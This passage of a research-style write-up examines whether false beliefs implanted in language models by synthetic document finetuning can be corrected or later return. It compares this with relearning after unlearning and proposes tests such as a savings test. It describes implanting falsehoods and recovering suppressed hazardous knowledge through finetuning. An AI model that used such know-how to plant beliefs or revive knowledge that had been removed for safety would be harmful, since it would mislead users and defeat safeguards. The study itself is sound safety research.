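These results suggest that the edits mask old facts more than they erase them. But the same vectors also improved recall in unedited models, from 35.8% to 55.1% on average, so some of the recovery may come from a general improvement in answering factual questions. The vectors could also have learned which answers are common for each kind of question. Baser and colleagues caution that recovering an answer does not prove that the old knowledge is intact in the model.

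Deleting components provides stronger evidence because it uses no facts and no training, so it can't have supplied the old answers. The model must still have had enough information to produce them after the edit. This is not very surprising, since a ROME edit changes only one matrix.

### Would any of this work on an SDF model?

The reversal studies all worked with knowledge edits, so they do not show whether any of these methods could remove an SDF belief. There are reasons to doubt that deleting components would work. A ROME edit is easy to find because it is in one matrix, has rank one, and is large compared with what was there before. AlphaEdit's changes are less prominent and were already much harder to isolate.

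An SDF adapter's change to each matrix also has a low rank, which helps a little. But the adapter changes many matrices, and its change to any one of them may be small. A change can't move any of a matrix's singular values by more than the change's own largest singular value, so a small change may leave the matrix's largest components almost as they were. Deleting those components throughout the model would then mostly remove ordinary knowledge.

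Anyone who has kept an SDF adapter can check this with little effort. They could merge it into a copy of the model and compare the largest components of each changed matrix with the adapter's contribution, (α/r)BA. If the two look nothing alike, reversing the belief this way is probably not worth trying. If they match closely, they could then delete those components, run the direct and indirect tests, and do the same with the clean twin. The adapter would serve only to test the method, because someone who has it can subtract it instead.

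Training a shared mask for SDF would be expensive. Writing documents for 3,000 claims at $80 each would cost $240,000 before any finetuning. A few dozen claims might be enough, but the mask would also have to cover many more matrices.

Learned prompts look easier to adapt because they don't depend on where the belief is stored. Slocum and colleagues found that telling SDF models about their false training barely weakened their beliefs, which suggests that an ordinary prompt would not recover much. Vectors trained to recover the true answers might do better. One of their models held 20 implanted falsehoods, so researchers could train the vectors on 15 of them and test whether the true answers to the other five come back. They would need to repeat the test with different splits and exclude falsehoods about events after the model's training cutoff.

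## How correction compares with relearning after unlearning

Models that seem to have lost some knowledge through unlearning often recover it after a little more finetuning, which researchers call relearning. This suggests that training on true documents may easily restore a true answer that false documents suppressed. But this corrective training also suppresses the false answer, and later finetuning might bring it back.

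| Case | Suppressed answer | What suppressed it | What might bring it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relearning | Content of the unlearned data | Unlearning | Finetuning, sometimes on unrelated text |
| Correction | 350°F, from pretraining | False documents | Corrective documents |
| Relapse | 450°F, from the false documents | Corrective documents | Later finetuning |

### Recovering facts by training on other facts

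If researchers finetune a model on facts it has unlearned and the model then states them, the finetuning may simply have taught it those facts again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by making a model unlearn five groups of facts, retraining it on four of them, and testing it on the fifth. The facts were independent, such as the years of unrelated events, so the four groups gave almost no help in guessing the fifth.

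They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and used three sets of facts from its pretraining. One unlearning method trained the model on statements of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions, which makes it a simple form of implanting falsehoods. The others were RMU, which disturbs the model's activations on the chosen subject, and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the facts with ordinary training on other text. Their measure was

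recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sets. This is described in the abstract as 88% of the accuracy before unlearning, but the formula compares two retrained models. Training on wrong answers had lowered accuracy less than the other methods, so it left less to recover.

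The fourth set consisted of invented people's birth years, which the researchers first taught the model by finetuning. RMU's recovery rate was again high, but the rates for gradient difference and for wrong answers were below 35%. A model that had never learned the birth years reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so the recovery may have been little better than guessing. An earlier version of the study reported recovery on this set, but some names had more than one birth year, and removing the duplicates changed the result.

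The cake model learned 350°F in pretraining, like the first three sets, and 450°F in finetuning, like the birth years. On this evidence, the true temperature should return more easily than the false one. But birth years are short, isolated facts, so an SDF belief could be harder to erase than they are.

A low recovery rate doesn't prove a fact is gone. Deeb and Roger point out that a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so retraining on some facts would not recover the rest. They did check that their test could recover birth years they had deliberately hidden. They taught the birth years to the first half of the model's layers, then froze those layers and applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birth years fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%.

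They also give a strict definition of removal. If Y is the answer the model originally learned and U(θ) is its weights after unlearning, the information is gone when

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Suppose a coin toss had decided whether the false documents said 450°F or 500°F. After a correction that met this definition, nobody could work out the result of the toss from the weights. They might still be able to tell that the model had once learned some false temperature, so this standard is weaker than equivalence with a clean twin.

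### Teaching falsehoods as a form of unlearning

Wang and colleagues used SDF for unlearning. They finetuned models on documents containing incorrect information about hazardous topics, to override the correct information the models had learned. The models almost always gave the incorrect information, even in response to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Their other capabilities and their safety behaviour did not change.

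The truth was therefore hard to draw out with prompts, but finetuning can recover knowledge that prompts miss. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) tried both on a model whose accuracy on unlearned text had fallen from 78.9% to zero. Paraphrased prompts, a jailbreak and five worked examples each left accuracy at 0.03% or less. Finetuning on the unlearned text raised accuracy to 78.2%.

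The wrong-answer results from Deeb and Roger suggest that finetuning might also recover truths that SDF has suppressed. But their method used short texts that gave several conflicting wrong answers to each question, whereas SDF documents give one consistent account. To test this directly, Roger has proposed teaching a model 100 false facts, training it to distinguish true from false on 50 of them, and checking whether it can then do so on the other 50. Roger expected such training to recover the truth from the models of Wang and colleagues.

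That would be a problem for anyone who uses false documents to make dangerous knowledge inaccessible. For someone correcting a model, training on some of the true facts might restore others missing from the corrective documents, which could help when nobody has a complete list of the falsehoods.

### Which text brings knowledge back

Xu and colleagues also compared different kinds of retraining text. They used gradient ascent to make Yi-6B, a model with six billion parameters, unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code in response to 100 successive requests. They then finetuned it on the unlearned text, on similar text it was supposed to retain, or on unrelated text. Accuracy on the unlearned text was 78.9% originally and zero after unlearning. The table shows the accuracy after finetuning, with the amount of retraining text given as a percentage of the size of the unlearned data.

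| Amount of retraining text | Unlearned text | Retained text | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

They also measured how far the model's activations had moved. In each layer, they found the two directions along which the original model's activations varied most, and calculated the shifts Δ₁ and Δ₂ in the average activation along them. The distance for a model with L layers is

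d = (1/L) · Σ √(Δ₁² + Δ₂²)

Unlearning moved the model's activations 31.7 from their original position. After the largest amount of retraining, the remaining distance was 2.2 with the unlearned text, 7.5 with retained text and 9.1 with unrelated text. The activations had therefore largely returned, even when the retraining text was unrelated to the unlearned text.

Most of this recovery may have come from repairing general damage to the model. At a slightly lower learning rate, the same procedure cut accuracy on the retained text from 65.5% to 6.2%, so the model had lost much more than the data chosen for unlearning. Training on almost any sensible text might help a model in that state. A corrected cake model that writes fluently and answers other questions well does not have this damage.

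A more selective method, which changed only the most influential weights, gave a different result. It lowered accuracy to 27.8% on the unlearned text and 51.4% on the retained text. Finetuning on unrelated text then raised accuracy on the unlearned text only to 31.5%. Xu and colleagues call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and they are right to include "seemingly" because they did not report retraining this model on the unlearned text itself. Similarly, a corrected model might keep the true belief through a lot of unrelated finetuning but return to the false one after training on a few false documents.

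The distance partly predicted whether knowledge would return. Yi-6B recovered to 80.0% when its distance after unlearning was 11.5, but to only 2.1% when the distance was 133. But distances aren't comparable across models and methods. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a distance of just 1.3 after aggressive unlearning with NPO, yet retraining raised its accuracy only to 43.6%, far below the original level. Anyone using this measure on a corrected model would first have to calibrate it for that model.

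The general collapse in Yi-6B may be more relevant to the capital models that could no longer play the card game after correction. Researchers could finetune those models on game questions about countries that were not part of the false training. If the models also recovered the ability to play with the affected countries, correction had probably suppressed that ability without destroying it.

### When ordinary finetuning revives the news

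Developers often finetune a model on general instructions, so it matters whether such data can undo unlearning. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (Klochkov, 2025) tested this on a Llama-2 7B model that had learned a collection of BBC news articles. The model answered 100 questions about the articles to be unlearned, and its score was the overlap between its answers and the correct ones.

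| Model | Score on unlearned news | Score on retained news | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 64.2 | 55.2 | 40.0 |
| After unlearning | 40.2 | 51.6 | 33.2 |
| After finetuning on instruction data | 58.1 | 53.8 | 40.8 |

A model that had never seen the unlearned articles scored 33.1 on them. Training on the instruction data reversed about three quarters of the drop, although that data was very unlikely to contain the same news.

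The rise in the MMLU score shows that the model also became better at answering questions in general. This improvement alone is unlikely to explain the result, because the score on retained news rose by only 2.2 points, compared with 17.9 for the unlearned news. Training the model that had never seen the articles on the same instruction data would have been a stronger check.

Word-for-word recall of the articles rose only from 12.3 to 14.3. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a much larger recovery with the same kind of news data. After NPO, finetuning on WinoGrande, a set of short puzzles about what pronouns refer to, raised the recall score from 2.53 to 57.27, close to the original 58.40. When the researchers changed the unlearning objective to make it withstand finetuning, the score stayed at zero after nearly every kind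 of finetuning they tried. How easily knowledge returns therefore depends on the unlearning method.

The best comparable evidence on correction is more reassuring. Tian and Rizoiu's corrected Llama and Gemma models still gave true answers after further training on neutral text, though general instruction data could have a different effect.

### Why the form of a sentence matters

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* suggests that later training on text in the same form as the false documents, even if it is about something else, could put the cake model at greater risk of relapse than training on texts about baking.

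The researchers made a Llama-2 7B chat model unlearn ten of the invented authors in TOFU, and then tested whether it would again give their full names. A typical question gave an author's birthplace and date of birth and asked for the name. They compared two kinds of retraining text:

- Other questions about the same authors, such as where a named author was born.
- Questions asking for the full names of different authors, in the same form as the test questions.

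They measured similarity of form by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes) / (length of the longer text)

The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the name questions about different authors and 0.23 for the other questions about the same authors.

After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on the other questions about the same authors did not bring back their names, even though these questions contained the names. Retraining on questions about different authors brought the names back after a few updates. The same happened with NPO and a third unlearning method.

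The names returned because unlearning had mainly suppressed the repeated wording around each name, such as "The full name of the author is", and retraining on the same wording restored it. When the researchers instead used varied paraphrases of the questions for unlearning, the names did not return after 50 unlearning steps. The paraphrases also did less damage to the model's knowledge about the other authors.

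In an earlier benchmark, text on the same topic restored unlearned knowledge most effectively. But the sets of text differed in size, so the larger ones gave the model more training. With equal numbers of updates, most of the advantage disappeared. In one test about Harry Potter, "Lorem ipsum" filler text worked about as well as passages about Harry Potter.

The harmless training most likely to bring back a corrected cake model's false belief may therefore be another round of SDF that uses the same tag and types of document but covers a different subject. Researchers could test this by finetuning both the corrected model and its clean twin on true synthetic documents about, say, bridge maintenance, and then asking both about oven temperatures. The effect may be weaker than in TOFU, because SDF documents vary far more than templated questions.

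### How unlearning can leave knowledge in place

*Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hong, Zou et al., 2024) offers an explanation of why unlearned knowledge returns so easily. The feed-forward network in each layer stores a set of vectors, which the model combines using coefficients that depend on the input. Finetuning could suppress a fact by changing the vectors or their coefficients.

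Researchers made two seven-billion-parameter models unlearn well-known concepts, then restored one part of each original model at a time. They scored recovery as 0 if restoring a part brought the predictions no closer to the original model's, and 1 if it made them identical. Restoring the stored vectors gave a score below 0.001, while restoring the coefficients in the last two or three layers gave at least 0.8. Unlearning had apparently changed how the models used their knowledge and left the stored vectors almost untouched.

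The high score is weaker evidence than it looks because the coefficients copied from near the original model's final layer may already encode the original answer. Copying them could therefore supply part of what the researchers were trying to recover. This problem doesn't affect the near-zero score for the stored vectors.

Researchers could run the same experiment on a corrected cake model, restoring parts of the implanted model to see which ones bring back 450°F. If restoring the late coefficients were enough and restoring the stored vectors made no difference, correction may have left much of the false story in place. Copying the same coefficients into the clean twin would show how much of the false answer they supply by themselves.

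### The savings test

A corrected model that never says 450°F may still relearn the false belief unusually fast. Psychologists use the term "savings" for the reduction in effort when someone learns something again. Hermann Ebbinghaus measured savings in the 1880s by relearning lists of syllables that he could no longer recite.

For a corrected model, the comparison is with a clean twin that has had the same corrective training. Both receive small, equal doses of the false documents, and researchers test them after each dose. If N is the number of documents a model needs before half of its answers are false, then

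savings = 1 − N(corrected) / N(twin)

Zero means the corrected model learns the falsehood no faster than the twin. A negative value would mean correction made the model more resistant to it. These invented figures show how the test might turn out, as percentages of answers that give 450°F.

| False documents so far | Corrected cake model | Clean twin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 250 | 8 | 0 |
| 500 | 24 | 1 |
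| 1,000 | 50 | 4 |
| 2,000 | 74 | 19 |
| 4,000 | 85 | 50 |
| 8,000 | 89 | 78 |

The corrected model needs 1,000 documents and the twin needs 4,000, so savings are 75%. The models look the same before the first dose and differ by only 11 points by 8,000 documents, so the doses have to be small enough to detect the larger difference in between.

Deeb and Roger criticise earlier tests of relearning speed for lacking a reliable baseline. If a model relearns something in 1,000 documents, we can't tell from that number alone whether the knowledge was hidden or gone. The twin provides a baseline for comparison.

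Savings still wouldn't prove that the false belief had survived. The corrected capital models preferred the true answer by a much smaller margin than their twins, and a smaller margin takes less training to reverse. As a control, researchers could teach fresh copies of both models a new falsehood, such as baking cakes at 250°F. If the corrected model needed 3,000 documents and the twin needed 4,000, the corrected model would learn the new falsehood 1.3 times as fast as the twin but the old one (450°F) four times as fast, so most of its advantage would be specific to the old falsehood.

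Even that advantage might come only from a weak preference for 350°F over 450°F. A more revealing version would use false documents that mention the oven temperature but not the other false details. If the corrected model also started recommending frozen butter and vinegar again, it must have retained some of the original false information, because the new documents couldn't have taught it those details. The clean twin would be unlikely to recommend them.

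The false documents should be new ones from the same pipeline, since a model might learn the original documents faster only because it has memorized their wording. Both models should be trained with the same method, because in the TOFU experiments low-rank adapters restored unlearned names faster than training all the weights did. Writing 8,000 documents would cost about $16 at the prices Slocum and colleagues paid, so the main expense would be repeating the training with several random seeds.

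No published study appears to have run a savings test on corrected beliefs. Le-Cascarino's project comes closest. It would become a savings test if the false belief were inserted again after the reversal, and the result compared with inserting it into a copy of the model that had never been trained on it.

### Where the parallel breaks down

Correction trains a model to give a new answer, whereas unlearning often leaves it without one. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a question about one of TOFU's invented authors. The original model named the book it had learned about. A model retrained without that author's data made up a plausible title, "The X-Ray of Shadows", while a collapsed model repeated the word "keen". An objective that only makes the original answer less likely can favour the gibberish over the invented title.

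The result can also depend on how strongly researchers apply a method. In *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), moderate unlearning produced many fluent substitutes and some broken sentences. Weaker unlearning often left the original facts in the answers, and stronger unlearning mostly produced empty answers.

Relapse could be easier when unlearning leaves no replacement answer. Suppose an unlearned model gives the old answer a probability of 2% and its best alternative 3%. The old answer will become the more likely of the two if its score rises by just over 0.4 relative to the alternative. Now suppose each temperature is one token, and a corrected model scores the true answer, 350°F, 5 points above the false one, 450°F. The false answer would need a relative rise of 5, about 12 times as much.

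The birth-year experiment is a reason not to rely too heavily on this argument, because recovery was low both after training on wrong answers and after gradient difference, which trains no replacement. The replacement also has to be specific. *K-Bench* (2026) describes a common method that trains models to say they don't know, which gives every forgotten question much the same answer. In the TOFU experiments, models trained to refuse were even more vulnerable to text in a similar form than unlearned models were.

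Later training data may also favour a corrected model over an unlearned one. Ordinary text about baking usually supports 350°F, so it would tend to reinforce the correction. An unlearned model has no such protection if its later training data includes the facts it was trained to forget.

When a false belief concerns an event after the training cutoff, the model has no suppressed truth to recover, but the false belief could still return after correction, as unlearned knowledge can.
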